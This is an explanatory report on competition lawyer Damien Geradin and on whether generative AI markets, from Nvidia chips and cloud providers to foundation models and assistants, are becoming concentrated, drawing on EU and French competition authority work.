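# Damien Geradin on market concentration and foundation models in generative AI

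## Damien Geradin and the question of competition in generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a request. The largest technology companies have invested heavily in it, and they already own much of what it runs on, from data centres to phone software. Competition authorities, the public bodies that police monopolies, cartels and mergers, therefore have to consider whether a few large technology firms will come to control generative AI, and whether to act before that happens.

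It is hard to decide when to intervene. Some digital markets tip, meaning that they shift toward one or a few firms that rivals then struggle to dislodge. If generative AI is such a market, an authority that waits for proof of harm will act too late to repair it, but if it isn't, early rules will burden companies that competition would have disciplined anyway. In March 2024 the AI Now Institute (2024), a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, argued for speed in a civil society submission to the European Commission, the EU's executive and main competition enforcer. It warned that action after the fact "will come too late and is unlikely to be effective". A year later, however, the Commission's top competition official, Olivier Guersent, said in an interview for Vasant and Hirst's *AI platform market too new to class services as gatekeepers* (2025) that it was too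 soon to tell whether the AI market would tip. Guersent's investigators were concentrating on the markets around it, where Nvidia, Google and Microsoft appeared dominant.

### Geradin's career and clients

Damien Geradin is a competition lawyer and law professor who has focused in recent years on digital platforms such as app stores, search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. He founded Geradin Partners, a specialist competition firm with offices in Brussels and London. The firm had ten full-time competition lawyers, according to Informa Connect's *Damien Geradin*, a speaker profile for a March 2025 conference. Geradin was previously a partner at Covington & Burling, a large international firm, where he co-headed the European litigation practice. He was then a partner at the smaller Euclid Law, according to PYMNTS's *Damien Geradin*.

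Alongside his practice, Geradin holds a chair at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, and he has held visiting posts at Columbia, Harvard, Michigan and Yale. He has published 21 books and more than 150 law review articles, and was the founding editor of the *Journal of Competition Law & Economics*. He also sits on a Commission expert group on standard-essential patents, which a manufacturer must use to make a product that follows a technical standard such as 5G. These details come from profiles of the kind that speakers and contributors usually supply themselves, which are a good guide to the posts he has held but less reliable on his reputation.

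Geradin's clients matter to a reader of his views. In May 2020 his firm opened a Platform Law Practice. The Platform Law Blog's *Geradin Partners sets up Platform Law Practice* (2020) cited growing concerns about dominance in digital markets. According to PYMNTS's *Geradin Partners Sets Up Digital Platform Law Practice* (2020), the release described a team with experience advising both platforms and businesses that rely on them. The second group, typically businesses such as app developers that must sell through Apple's App Store, is the one likely to be in dispute with a large platform. Neither the announcement nor the profiles name any clients or give the balance between the two kinds of work.

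Geradin's firm advertises its services both to platforms and to businesses that depend on them, so it has a professional interest on both sides of the debate over rules that force platforms open. This affects which problems he notices and writes about, but it doesn't make his arguments wrong, and a practitioner who has worked on these cases will know things that an outside academic won't. The same conflict between platforms and the businesses that depend on them now exists in AI, where a company that makes a chatbot may need access to a competitor's phone, messaging service or cloud.

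### Geradin's record on platforms and on AI

No article, blog post, lecture or press comment by Geradin on concentration in generative AI has been found. He does have a body of work on platforms, some of it close to the subject.

Geradin announced the launch of his firm's blog, The Platform Law Blog (2020), on 29 April 2020, for commentary on platforms, competition policy and privacy. On 9 April 2021, he joined a one-hour panel at Fordham Law School's annual intellectual property conference. The transcript, *7B Competition & Four Concurrent Sessions. Antitrust* (Lim, Geradin and colleagues, 2021), is the fullest record of Geradin speaking at an event with AI in its title. He discussed the difference between American and European competition law and the Commission's cases against Google, Apple, Amazon and Facebook. He also discussed the EU's plan to regulate platforms directly, since in his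 view competition law had proved "largely ineffective" against them.

The panel's discussion of AI focused on how competition authorities might use it themselves, for instance to detect cartels or search a company's documents. Near the end, the moderator, Daryl Lim, invited Geradin and two others by name to add something. Thomas Nachbar of the University of Virginia responded, and Geradin did not speak again. This is unsurprising, since the panel took place some nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made generative AI a mass product.

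His signed posts from 2021 and early 2022 are also only about platforms. Geradin wrote about the Dutch competition authority's decision against Apple over payments in dating apps, the American court case between Apple and game developer Epic Games, and, repeatedly, the EU's draft platform law. The tone is seldom neutral. In one headline he asks whether Apple is "a threat to the rule of law", and in another he calls a critical British report on mobile phone ecosystems "a great piece of work".

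Early 2024 is the most telling period because the European Commission was then asking for public views on competition in generative AI. The consultation ran from 9 January to 11 March and drew about 120 contributions on the subject, according to the Commission's *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (2024). During those weeks and the rest of that spring, posts on the Platform Law Blog instead covered Apple's new terms for app developers, a British telecoms merger, and the day the EU's platform law became binding. Geradin and a partner, Stijn Huijts, also interviewed the management scholar Joost Rietveld about platform strategy. In March 2025 Geradin was on the programme of a Stockholm conference with an update on Article 102, the EU Treaty's rule against abuse of dominance. Geradin Partners' posts from late 2025 into 2026 deal mostly with online content rules, data protection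 and court jurisdiction.

Readers could mistake the views of several people who write alongside Geradin for his own. Tom Smith covered the British digital markets bill for the blog, and Konstantina Bania has written there about copyright and news content. Daniel Mandrescu, a legal consultant at the firm who teaches at Leiden University, wrote his doctoral dissertation on how Article 102 applies to dominant platforms. The closest thing to a Tilburg position on generative AI is *Two Views on Regulating Competition in Generative AI*, an essay by van der Veer and Bostoen (2024) that Geradin did not co-write.

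Geradin's views on platforms don't establish what he thinks about AI. He thought enforcement against platforms came too slowly, and he may want early action on AI too. But that criticism, made in 2021, concerned companies such as Google, whose dominance the Commission had already established in formal decisions. Whether any developer of AI models holds a similar position is disputed, so someone could consistently want fast rules for app stores and a slower approach to chatbots.

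### The AI stack, from chip to user

The AI stack is the supply chain that runs from chips through cloud computing, data and models to the products people use. Google's Gemini is a useful example because Google is active at nearly every step.

The chain begins with the chips used to train and run large models. This work requires a huge number of simple calculations at the same time, which ordinary processors do slowly. Many developers use specialised chips from Nvidia, while Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Data centres hold thousands of these chips, and the processing power they supply is called compute. Google uses some of its compute for its own products and rents out the rest through its cloud business. It is one of the hyperscalers, the few very large cloud providers that also include Amazon and Microsoft.

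The next step is training, which turns compute and data into a model. The Autorité de la concurrence (2025), the French competition authority, describes it as the initial learning process that fixes a model's parameters, or "weights". These numbers determine what the model produces. For text, the model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. Repeating this a vast number of times produces a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many uses. Some developers publish the weights so that others can download and run the model, which is then called an open-weight model. Google keeps the weights of its main Gemini models private and sells access to the models.

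Google distributes Gemini as a chatbot, within its other products, and through other companies' devices. In June 2024, the Commission decided to ask market participants about Google's arrangement to pre-install Gemini Nano on certain Samsung devices, as Fortune's *EU to grill Microsoft rivals about OpenAI investment* (2024) reported. Buyers of these devices get Google's model without choosing it. Gemini Nano is a version small enough to run on a phone, so requests need not travel to a data centre.

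Lawyers call a company vertically integrated when it operates at several levels of one supply chain. Vertical integration can be efficient, since a company that designs both the chip and the model can fit one to the other. But it also raises the risk of foreclosure, where a firm that controls an input or a route to customers that its rivals need refuses it to them or offers it on worse terms. Microsoft made the case against Google in its reply to the Commission's consultation, citing Google's large store of data and its AI-optimised chips, according to Reuters' *Microsoft singles out Google's competitive edge in generative AI* (2024). The description is fair but incomplete, and Microsoft had a strong incentive to direct the Commission's attention away from itself, since it competes with Google in cloud computing, search and AI and was then the main backer of OpenAI.

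The terms "upstream" (nearer the source of supply) and "downstream" (nearer the user) also recur in this debate. *Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* (2025), an article on competition along the chain, puts chips, cloud services and proprietary data upstream. The terms are relative. At Fordham, Geradin called the App Store upstream because he was comparing it with the music services that reach listeners through it.

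### Dominance, abuse, mergers and the Digital Markets Act

Dominance is lawful in itself under EU law. A company is dominant when it can behave to an appreciable extent independently of its competitors, its customers and ultimately consumers. The Court of Justice set out this test in the *United Brands* case of 1978. To apply it, an authority first defines the market, then looks at market shares and at how hard it would be for a newcomer to enter.

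Article 102 forbids a company to abuse a dominant position by exploiting its customers unfairly or by shutting out rivals through means other than better products and prices. Geradin told the Fordham panel that the Commission's platform cases usually rest on a theory of vertical leveraging, in which a company uses its power in one market to distort competition in the next. Spotify, for example, accused Apple of using the App Store in this way against rival music services. According to Pinsent Masons' *Messaging platform faces EU antitrust scrutiny over AI restrictions*, the Commission has since opened an AI case under the same article over new terms that would bar AI providers from a WhatsApp business tool if AI is their main service. The Commission sent formal objections to Meta, WhatsApp's owner, in February 2026.

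Under merger control rules, large deals need approval from the competition authority when they give one company lasting control over another, and the authority can block them or attach conditions. The control requirement limits which AI deals can be reviewed, because big technology companies have often bought minority stakes or signed partnerships instead of making takeovers. The Commission examined Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control, and so could not review the deal as a merger.

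The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law that sets duties in advance for gatekeepers, companies that the Commission designates because many businesses depend on them to reach users. Under the DMA, the Commission does not have to define a market and prove dominance or harm each time. *Will the EU Designate AI Under the Digital Markets Act?* (Kirkwood, 2025) lists Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta, Microsoft and Booking.com as gatekeepers, each for particular "core platform services" such as a search engine or an operating system. The law does not list AI as a core platform service, but in a 2024 speech published by IEU Monitoring (2024), the Commission took the position that the DMA covers AI embedded in a listed service. That would include Gemini inside Google Search, while the stand-alone Gemini app would be a harder case.

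## How control of chips, cloud, data and talent could concentrate the market

The argument that the market could become concentrated is that a few large technology companies already control, through their older businesses, much of the compute, data, talent and distribution that model developers need, and compete with the newcomers that have to buy from them. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, told a Brussels conference in June 2026 that economic, technological and informational power was gathering in "the very same few hands" and that AI was speeding this up (MLex, 2026).

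Competition authorities, economists and campaigners, not Geradin, have argued that control of chips, cloud, data and talent could concentrate the AI market. His closest contribution is the theory of vertical leveraging that he described at Fordham. The theory is easy to extend to AI, but whether it holds there depends on facts about AI inputs that he wasn't discussing.

Many of those facts are in the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 24-A-05 of 28 June 2024* (2024), which followed a public consultation and a hearing with Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI, among others. The Autorité found high barriers to entry and concluded that the large companies' access to inputs and their presence in many connected markets "create the conditions for strong concentration, to their benefit". It thought it premature to say which companies had market power in which markets, and an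 opinion of this kind does not decide whether anyone has broken the law. Much of the evidence consists of statements from unnamed companies with a stake in the outcome. The Autorité has kept working on the subject and co-hosted a meeting in Paris on 4 December 2026, described in its *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Competition*, Barennes and Belle (2024) reviewed the French competition authority's (FCA's) opinion for The Platform Law Blog. Marc Barennes is a key contact at Geradin's firm, according to Legal 500's *Geradin Partners*, but the post gives Barennes and Belle's view, not Geradin's. They read the opinion as "a clear statement of the FCA's priorities" and as a framework that companies can use to check their own conduct. Competition lawyers have some interest in telling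 companies that an authority is serious about enforcement, but Barennes and Belle are probably right. The opinion went through the practices that worried the FCA and the laws it could use against them, and FCA investigators had already carried out a surprise inspection in the graphics card sector in September 2023.

### Chips and the cost of training

Most developers train models on graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells. One respondent told the Autorité de la concurrence that training would take 1,000 times as long without them. Nvidia's H100, the benchmark chip in 2024, cost between €30,000 and €40,000, and the largest models needed tens of thousands of chips. At those prices, 20,000 chips would cost €600 million to €800 million, before buildings, electricity or cooling.

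From 2023 onward, demand for chips exceeded supply, so money wasn't always enough to get them. The shortage favored the large technology companies, which could buy in bulk and negotiate preferential agreements with chip suppliers.

Nvidia's position also depends on software. Developers use its CUDA programming environment almost everywhere, and CUDA works only with Nvidia's chips. AMD, a competing chipmaker, offers a similar system called ROCm, but one respondent described its use as very marginal. A developer that switches from Nvidia must adapt and retest its code, so a rival chip has to be cheaper or better by enough to justify that work.

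Google and Amazon have responded by designing their own chips, and large technology companies have started to develop alternatives to CUDA. This weakens Nvidia but helps start-ups less, because they still have to get their chips from a very large company. Cheaper methods of training and adapting models help newcomers more. A "mixture of experts" model activates only part of its network for each input, and low-rank adaptation adjusts a model by training a small set of added numbers instead of all its weights. Public supercomputers also help. Researchers at CentraleSupélec, a French engineering school, trained the model CroissantLLM on the Jean Zay supercomputer. Access is free to those who contribute to open science, for example by publishing their work, which suits universities better than companies that want to keep their work secret.

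*Competition in GenAI*, a later assessment by the think tank cep, still identified compute as the most significant bottleneck, made worse by growing energy demand. Market leaders can also make the same efficiency gains as their rivals and use what they save to train a larger model.

### The natural monopoly argument

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the most capable models would have "a tendency towards natural monopoly", largely because of high training costs. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could. Water supply is the usual example, since nobody gains from a second set of pipes under the same street.

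Suppose training a model costs €1 billion and 100 million people want to use one. A single developer can recover its costs at €10 per user. If five developers split the users equally, each must spend €1 billion and recover €50 per user. A developer that gets ahead can therefore charge less or spend more on its next model, and either choice brings in more users. The same model can also write code, summarise contracts and answer customers' questions, so its owner can spread the cost over many products. Economists call these effects economies of scale and scope.

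The single developer's cost advantage shrinks once the cost of answering users' requests is included. The Autorité pointed out that, unlike many digital services, generative AI has a substantial cost for each additional use, because every answer takes computing power. If serving a user costs €40 a year in the example, the single developer's cost per user is €50 and each of the five competitors' is €90. The competitors' costs are then less than twice the single developer's, down from five times. The argument also depends on most users wanting the single best model. Customers who are happy with a cheaper or more specialised one can keep several developers in business.

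Vipra and Korinek had very little market history to draw on when they made their forecast. By November 2024, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) described "fierce competition among the leading players", though they still thought that economies of scale and scope might concentrate the market later.

Open-weight models let a business avoid part of the cost of training, because it can download a model that someone else paid to train. The Autorité thought that this could help competition in adapting and running models, but that it did "little or nothing" for a company that wants to train its own foundation model. So open weights can greatly increase the number of companies selling AI services without adding many that develop frontier models.

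### Cloud computing

Few companies outside the largest technology groups own enough computing power to train a large model. The Autorité named Meta and Samsung among the exceptions. Everyone else rents, which makes entry easier in one way because a start-up pays for what it uses, avoids a huge initial investment and doesn't own chips that soon go out of date.

Cloud providers offer start-ups credits for free computing, and the Autorité found particularly high levels of them in this sector. A start-up may build its systems around one provider's tools while the credits last. When they run out, it must either pay that provider's prices or pay to move its data and rewrite its software for another provider. It is awkward for an authority to object to the credits because they benefit young companies.

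Cloud providers also run marketplaces for models. Amazon Bedrock, Google's Model Garden and Microsoft's Azure AI let businesses choose from a range of models, and most of the businesses that use them are already customers of the cloud provider. Developers can also sell directly, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The Autorité itself described developers doing this, so it went too far in describing the marketplaces as seemingly the only way for developers to reach consumers and companies. But the marketplaces are important enough that the Autorité asked the Commission to consider designating their operators as gatekeepers under the DMA.

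Competition between cloud providers is the main limit on this power. Model developers have good reason to sell through as many clouds as possible, and specialist providers such as CoreWeave also rent out AI chips. The EU's Data Act and a French law of May 2024 also cover some of the practices that make it difficult to leave a provider. Exclusive agreements with model developers increase a cloud provider's power, and several respondents told the Autorité they were worried about them. Some were also uneasy about Nvidia's investment in CoreWeave, which ties CoreWeave more closely to its main supplier.

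### Data

The volume of text needed for training is a weaker barrier than it looks. Meta reported using more than 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, to train its Llama 3 model. In May 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, released FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens taken from a free archive of the web. A few weeks after Llama 3 came out, any newcomer could get about as much text as Meta had used. Sorting good text from bad is harder than obtaining it. One respondent told the Autorité de la concurrence that cleaning and scoring data can take several months, and developers rarely disclose exactly what they train on.

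Private data gives incumbents a clearer advantage. Google owns YouTube, and it agreed to pay $60 million a year for data from the discussion site Reddit. Such sources will matter more if developers run short of public text, as some respondents feared, or if courts restrict its use. *The New York Times* has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over training on its articles. A general duty to pay for such material could protect the largest AI companies as well as publishers, because those companies can best afford the licences. The Autorité suggested that rights holders vary their prices by use and sell their content in bundles, which would cut the cost of negotiating many separate deals.

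Users create data too. When they rate an answer, correct it or ask again, the developer can use their reactions to improve the next model. A better model attracts more users, who supply more reactions. The Autorité called this a cumulative network effect, and it is the part of the data argument most like the case against dominant search engines. The effect is weaker if the hundred-millionth correction improves a model much less than the millionth did, because a smaller company can then catch up. Developers can also train on synthetic data, which AI models generate, although this may introduce bias and more errors.

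### Talent

Training a large model takes experience that people get only by working on large models. Companies with plenty of compute can therefore offer specialists the best place to learn, as well as high salaries. Sometimes they hire almost a whole team, as Microsoft did when it took on most of the 70 staff of the start-up Inflection.

Unlike chips and data, however, staff can leave a large company to start their own. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and Anthropic's came from OpenAI. The companies the Autorité consulted had no particular concerns about hiring restrictions at the time. Taken alone, talent looks like the weakest of these barriers, but a team that leaves a large company still has to pay for compute. Investment in the sector rose sixfold between 2022 and 2023, to more than €20 billion. Much of the funding start-ups need comes from the companies they hope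 to compete with, as in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI.

### Products people already use

An incumbent can reach users who weren't looking for a model by adding its own to products they already use, as Microsoft has done by adding its Copilot assistant to Bing and its office software. The Future of Life Institute's *Competition in Generative AI*, a response to the Commission's 2024 consultation from a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, warned that combining concentrated development resources with distribution through search, social media, operating systems and app stores could produce a winner-take-all outcome. *Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* goes further and places the greatest risk of tipping and foreclosure near the user, above all on mobile phones, even though authorities have paid more attention to chips and cloud.

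Geradin has written about this kind of bottleneck, but only for ordinary apps. In *Ten Reasons Why Apple’s App Store Terms are Still Not Compliant*, written six months after Apple's deadline to comply, Geradin (2024) described the DMA's app store rules as a way to promote competition in app distribution and make access to Apple's store fairer. If he is right that Apple was still not complying, a legal duty to open a route to users can take a long time to produce real access, and AI developers could face similar delays.

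An AI assistant needs access to a phone's functions as well as a place in its app store. According to *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, a rival assistant on a phone that runs Google's Android must be easy for the user to summon. It also needs information about what the user is doing, the ability to act on the device and access to the model resources built into the system. In April 2026 the Commission published draft rules that would make Google give qualifying rivals this access. Without it, a rival can still offer a chatbot but will struggle to offer an assistant that books a taxi or answers a message. ChatGPT's success is evidence against the argument about distribution, since OpenAI had no operating system or search engine when it launched, but that evidence may be less reassuring if people come to expect assistants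 that act across their apps.

### When it pays to shut out a rival

According to the Autorité, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, operate along the whole AI supply chain, while Amazon, Apple, Meta and Nvidia operate at some levels of it. A company in this position may be able to harm its rivals, but it won't necessarily do so. Competition authorities usually ask whether the company is able to foreclose rivals, whether it has an incentive to, and whether doing so would damage competition.

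A company's ability to shut out a rival by refusing to supply it depends on the rival's alternatives. If a model developer can move to another cloud within a month at little cost, a refusal to serve it achieves nothing. Refusing also loses the company a paying customer, so its incentive to refuse depends on whether doing so would be profitable overall.

In an invented example, a cloud firm earns a margin of 20 on each customer of a rival's model that it hosts, and 50 on each customer of its own model. If it refuses to host the rival, it loses 20 on every one of the rival's customers and gains 50 on each one who switches to its own model. Refusing is therefore profitable only if more than 40% of them switch. If the rival has 1,000 customers, the firm ends up 5,000 worse off if 300 switch and 10,000 better off if 600 do.

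The threshold falls if the cloud firm hosts other models. Suppose 300 customers switch to its own model and another 300 go to a third developer on the same cloud, from which the firm also earns a margin of 20 per customer. The firm now recovers 21,000, so refusal is profitable even though only 30% chose its own model. A cloud provider that hosts many developers can thus have more reason to shut one out. The firm might also keep the rival as a customer but give it slower service or later access to new chips, which would cost less in lost sales and be harder to prove.

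Refusing to supply a rival, even when profitable, may do little damage to competition if customers still have plenty of good models to choose from. *Antitrust & AI supply chains* therefore treats the danger as conditional on particular layers of the chain becoming concentrated and firms extending their power from one layer to another. A company that profits from a rival's growth also has a reason to keep supplying it. Google, for example, has a partnership with Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Gemini.

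A company can also foreclose rivals by cutting them off from customers. *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?* distinguishes input foreclosure, such as denying a rival equal access to data or device features, from distribution foreclosure through pre-installation, tying and favouring one's own products. Meta's WhatsApp policy is an example of distribution foreclosure, since Meta controlled the service and had its own assistant to promote. In June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore rivals' free access to WhatsApp while its investigation continued (Law Society of Ireland, *Meta’s AI rivals must have WhatsApp access*, 2026). The Commission considered the order necessary to prevent "serious and irreparable damage" to competition among general-purpose assistants.

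## Whether the market for foundation models is concentrated

The arguments for concentration were mostly predictions. As of late 2026, the evidence supports them for chips, where one company dominates, and partly for cloud computing, where three companies lead. It supports them least for foundation models, because far more developers have caught up with OpenAI than the 2023 forecasts suggested. Most users, however, still choose an assistant from one of three companies.

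### The case that competition is working

Economists at two consultancies argued the opposite in June 2025. RBB Economics wrote a report for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade association that supported the work. RBB's *Prompt (market) response* (2025), a summary of the report, describes "vibrant competition" between specialised and vertically integrated firms. It says that companies of all sizes were buying from several suppliers, that new technical tools were making switching cheaper, and that open models offered an alternative to proprietary ones. RBB found no evidence of foreclosure and advised authorities to act only on clear evidence of harm. The finding on foreclosure is now out of date, because the Commission opened its WhatsApp investigation into Meta six months later, though one case doesn't show that the whole market is closing.

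In *Contested Ground*, Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) explain in more detail why one or a few firms might not come to dominate generative AI. They have ties to the industry too. Three of the four work at the consultancy Charles River Associates and have advised technology companies, including Microsoft over its partnership with OpenAI. The fourth, Chiara Farronato of Harvard, joined an advisory council at Anthropic after the team had collected its data.

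They compare generative AI with the search engines and social networks of the 2000s. A social network becomes more useful with each friend who joins, while a chatbot works much the same however many people use it. Developers can use every click to improve a search engine, but long conversations with a chatbot are harder to learn from. Search is also free, so no rival can undercut it on price. AI models are expensive to run, so developers charge for the better ones and a newcomer can offer a cheaper alternative.

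Two of these differences have since narrowed. In October 2025 OpenAI began letting companies such as Booking.com and Spotify offer their services inside ChatGPT, so more users can attract more services, which attract more users. In early 2026 it started testing advertisements, which fund free search engines, in the free version of ChatGPT. Asoni and colleagues had warned that the old tipping mechanisms could return if AI models became part of platforms that collect a lot of user data.

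In a survey included in the same paper, 80.4% of the 281 respondents who answered the question about models said their organisation used more than one, and 38.4% reported four or more. For cloud providers, 47.4% of 171 respondents reported using several. The team recruited people through the mailing list of a Harvard institute for digital business, and only 0.5% of those it contacted gave usable answers, so the sample probably leans toward people with a strong interest in technology. A company also counts as using several models if one team is trying out Claude while everyone else uses Copilot. The survey is decent evidence that customers know the alternatives, but it doesn't measure how much business the alternatives get.

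Falling costs also help newcomers. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford figures cited in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, a study by Küsters and Kullas (2026) for the think tank cep. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on an earlier one that had cost $5.6 million to train. But customers now ask for more, and a company that offers agents needs far more compute for each user. The trade publication PPC Land reports an estimate by the consultancy EY that an AI agent spent an average of $1.20 on organising a complex task in 2026, compared with 4 cents for a single answer in 2023. The two jobs are different, so the figures don't measure a change in the price of the same work.

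### How the definition of the market changes the answer

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with 100 equal firms scores 100. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

Suppose four developers sell access to the most capable models, with invented shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The squares of these shares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, so the index is 3,000. If customers would be just as happy with an open-weight model that they run themselves, the market is wider. The four developers hold only half of it, with shares of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and five other developers hold 10% each. The original four now contribute 750 to the index and the others 500, for a total of 1,250. The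 wider definition turns a highly concentrated market into one that would worry an authority much less, even though no customer has switched developers.

To choose between the two definitions, an authority asks whether customers would switch if the price rose by a small but lasting amount, usually 5% to 10%. Küsters and Kullas cite research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many AI models. Closed models accounted for 80% of use there even though they cost six times as much on average as open ones. If customers accept a price difference that large, a further 10% increase may not make many of them switch, and open models may belong in a separate market. However, OpenRouter handles only about 1% of global use, and some customers may be paying for reliability or support that benchmark scores don't capture.

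The market could also be defined more narrowly than "foundation models". Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that in mid-2025 Anthropic's Claude had 42% of the market for code generation and OpenAI had 21%. A company with a modest share of all AI use can thus lead in one valuable kind of work.

### Chips and cloud

Concentration is clearest in chips. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. Its gross margin was 74.8%, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), so every $100 of sales had direct costs of about $25. High demand explains the sales, but the wide margin also suggests that rivals haven't yet forced Nvidia to cut its prices much.

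In January 2026, Küsters and Kullas put Nvidia's share of AI chips at 80% to 92%. The top figure comes from a source about graphics cards for PCs, so their other estimate, 80% to 90% of chips for AI training, is safer. Even an 80% share gives a concentration index of at least 6,400. The main uncertainty is how to count the TPUs that Google uses itself or rents out. Counting only chips sold would leave them out and make Nvidia look more dominant than counting all the computing done.

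Nvidia's largest customers have the best chance of weakening its position. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing, puts sales to hyperscale customers at $60.1 billion, more than half of the data centre total. Some of these customers already design their own chips, but they still need a factory to make them. Asoni and colleagues count only about five chip manufacturers, compared with roughly 20 chip designers and 85 foundation model developers. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, which may leave less manufacturing capacity for its rivals.

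Cloud computing is less concentrated. In the second quarter of 2025, the latest period for which Küsters and Kullas give figures, Amazon had 30% of the global market, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. These shares add 1,469 to the index, and the many smaller providers probably add little, so the total is likely below the American threshold of 1,800.

That figure covers every kind of cloud service, including storage and website hosting. A developer that needs thousands of AI chips in one place has fewer options, although it can also turn to specialists such as CoreWeave, which are small in the cloud market as a whole. Electricity could reduce the options further. Large AI data centres already draw more than 100 megawatts, and many hyperscalers plan sites of about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Küsters and Kullas expect only the largest companies to be able to secure that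 much power reliably.

### Models and their users

Models are where the early fears have needed the most revision. In September 2023 GPT-4 was well ahead of every competitor. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers with a model better than the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, where people compare two answers and pick the better one. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. The leading models had also become close substitutes. OpenAI's best model was 37 points ahead of Google's, and the leaderboard's formula turns a lead of Δ points into a probability of winning:

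P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

A 37-point lead gives 55.3%, so users would have preferred Google's answer almost 45% of the time.

With products this similar, developers compete mainly on price. Korinek and Vipra reported that prices barely covered the cost of answering requests. Customers benefit, but a developer that earns so little on each request can't fund its next model from sales and has to rely on investors or a profitable parent company. So even though competition was fierce in 2024, the number of developers could later fall if some run out of money.

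The think tank cep also changed its mind. Its March 2024 study described a "winner-takes-most" market for models. By January 2026, Küsters and Kullas thought this concern had fallen significantly. They were as worried as before about compute, slightly more worried about training data, and more worried about the services that people use. They also thought the improvement in the model market might not last if the next generation of models cost much more to build.

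The lead has since changed hands. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (2026). OpenAI and Google make the other strongest public models. The best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind, but close enough for many businesses. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies adopting Chinese models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The companies found them cheap, easy to customise and good enough. The chairs consider this a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. If they succeed, American developers will face less competition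 for those customers.

Developers of open-weight models also need somewhere to publish them, and the main site is Hugging Face. Nvidia has agreed to buy it, according to secwatch.observer's summary. Nvidia, the dominant chipmaker, would then own the main distribution channel for the models that do most to keep the market open.

The market is more concentrated among users. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026). "Agents" here includes chatbots, which can increasingly carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Even if the three companies had equal shares of 28%, they would contribute 2,352 to the index, well above the American threshold. The data come from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, and may miss some use of assistants built into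 other products.

Market shares can shift a lot between the leaders even when the concentration index is high. The full text of the Autorité de la concurrence's opinion (2026) cites a June 2026 news report that ChatGPT had lost its majority of the market for the first time. Gemini had more than 900 million monthly users in May 2026, up from 400 million a year earlier. OpenAI is still very large, with more than 900 million weekly users by March, but the leader in a market that has tipped would not usually lose share this quickly.

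### Inputs or distribution

The main dispute is whether a dominant company would get its power from inputs such as chips and cloud computing, or from the phones, search engines and agents through which people reach AI. The answer affects how far Geradin's experience with app store cases applies to AI, since those cases were about distribution.

Küsters and Kullas make the best argument for worrying about inputs. They argue that newcomers such as DeepSeek keep appearing because they can still rent compute, obtain data and hire experts, and that few will manage this if future models need gigawatt data centres. They therefore don't accept that these newcomers show the market can correct itself without faster enforcement. Their prediction is plausible, but people made a similar one about GPT-4, and more than a dozen developers caught up with it.

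Phones are central to the case for worrying about distribution instead. *Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications*, which George Washington University's Competition Lab published in December 2025, gives two reasons: companies are building models into operating systems and developing agents that act for the user. Both could make it harder for users to leave.

The French authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has also moved in this direction, studying mainly inputs in 2024 and agents in 2026. *AI agents*, its summary of the new opinion, reports that entering the market was easier than growing in it. A start-up can build an agent on another company's model without training its own, but it then has to win over people who already have Copilot in their office software, Gemini on their Android phone or Meta AI in WhatsApp. The longer people use an agent, the more information it holds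 about them, and they may lose that information if they switch.

Control of a popular agent would also give a company power over other businesses. Yann Guthmann, an official at the authority, suggested that ChatGPT could become "the web for a lot of the population" in five or ten years (Boyce, 2026, *AI chatbot's potential to become web 'gateways' set for French opinion*). The authority tested how agents choose sources by putting 550 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini in May 2026. When asked to help find a product or service, ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for 87.4% of the questions but cited it in only 1% of its answers, according to PPC Land. The authority warned that the results were not statistically significant, but they do show how hard it can be for a shopper or a shop to know why an agent recommended something. Agents still supply less than 5% of the traffic to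 online shops, though the authority thinks this could reach 20% to 25% by 2030.

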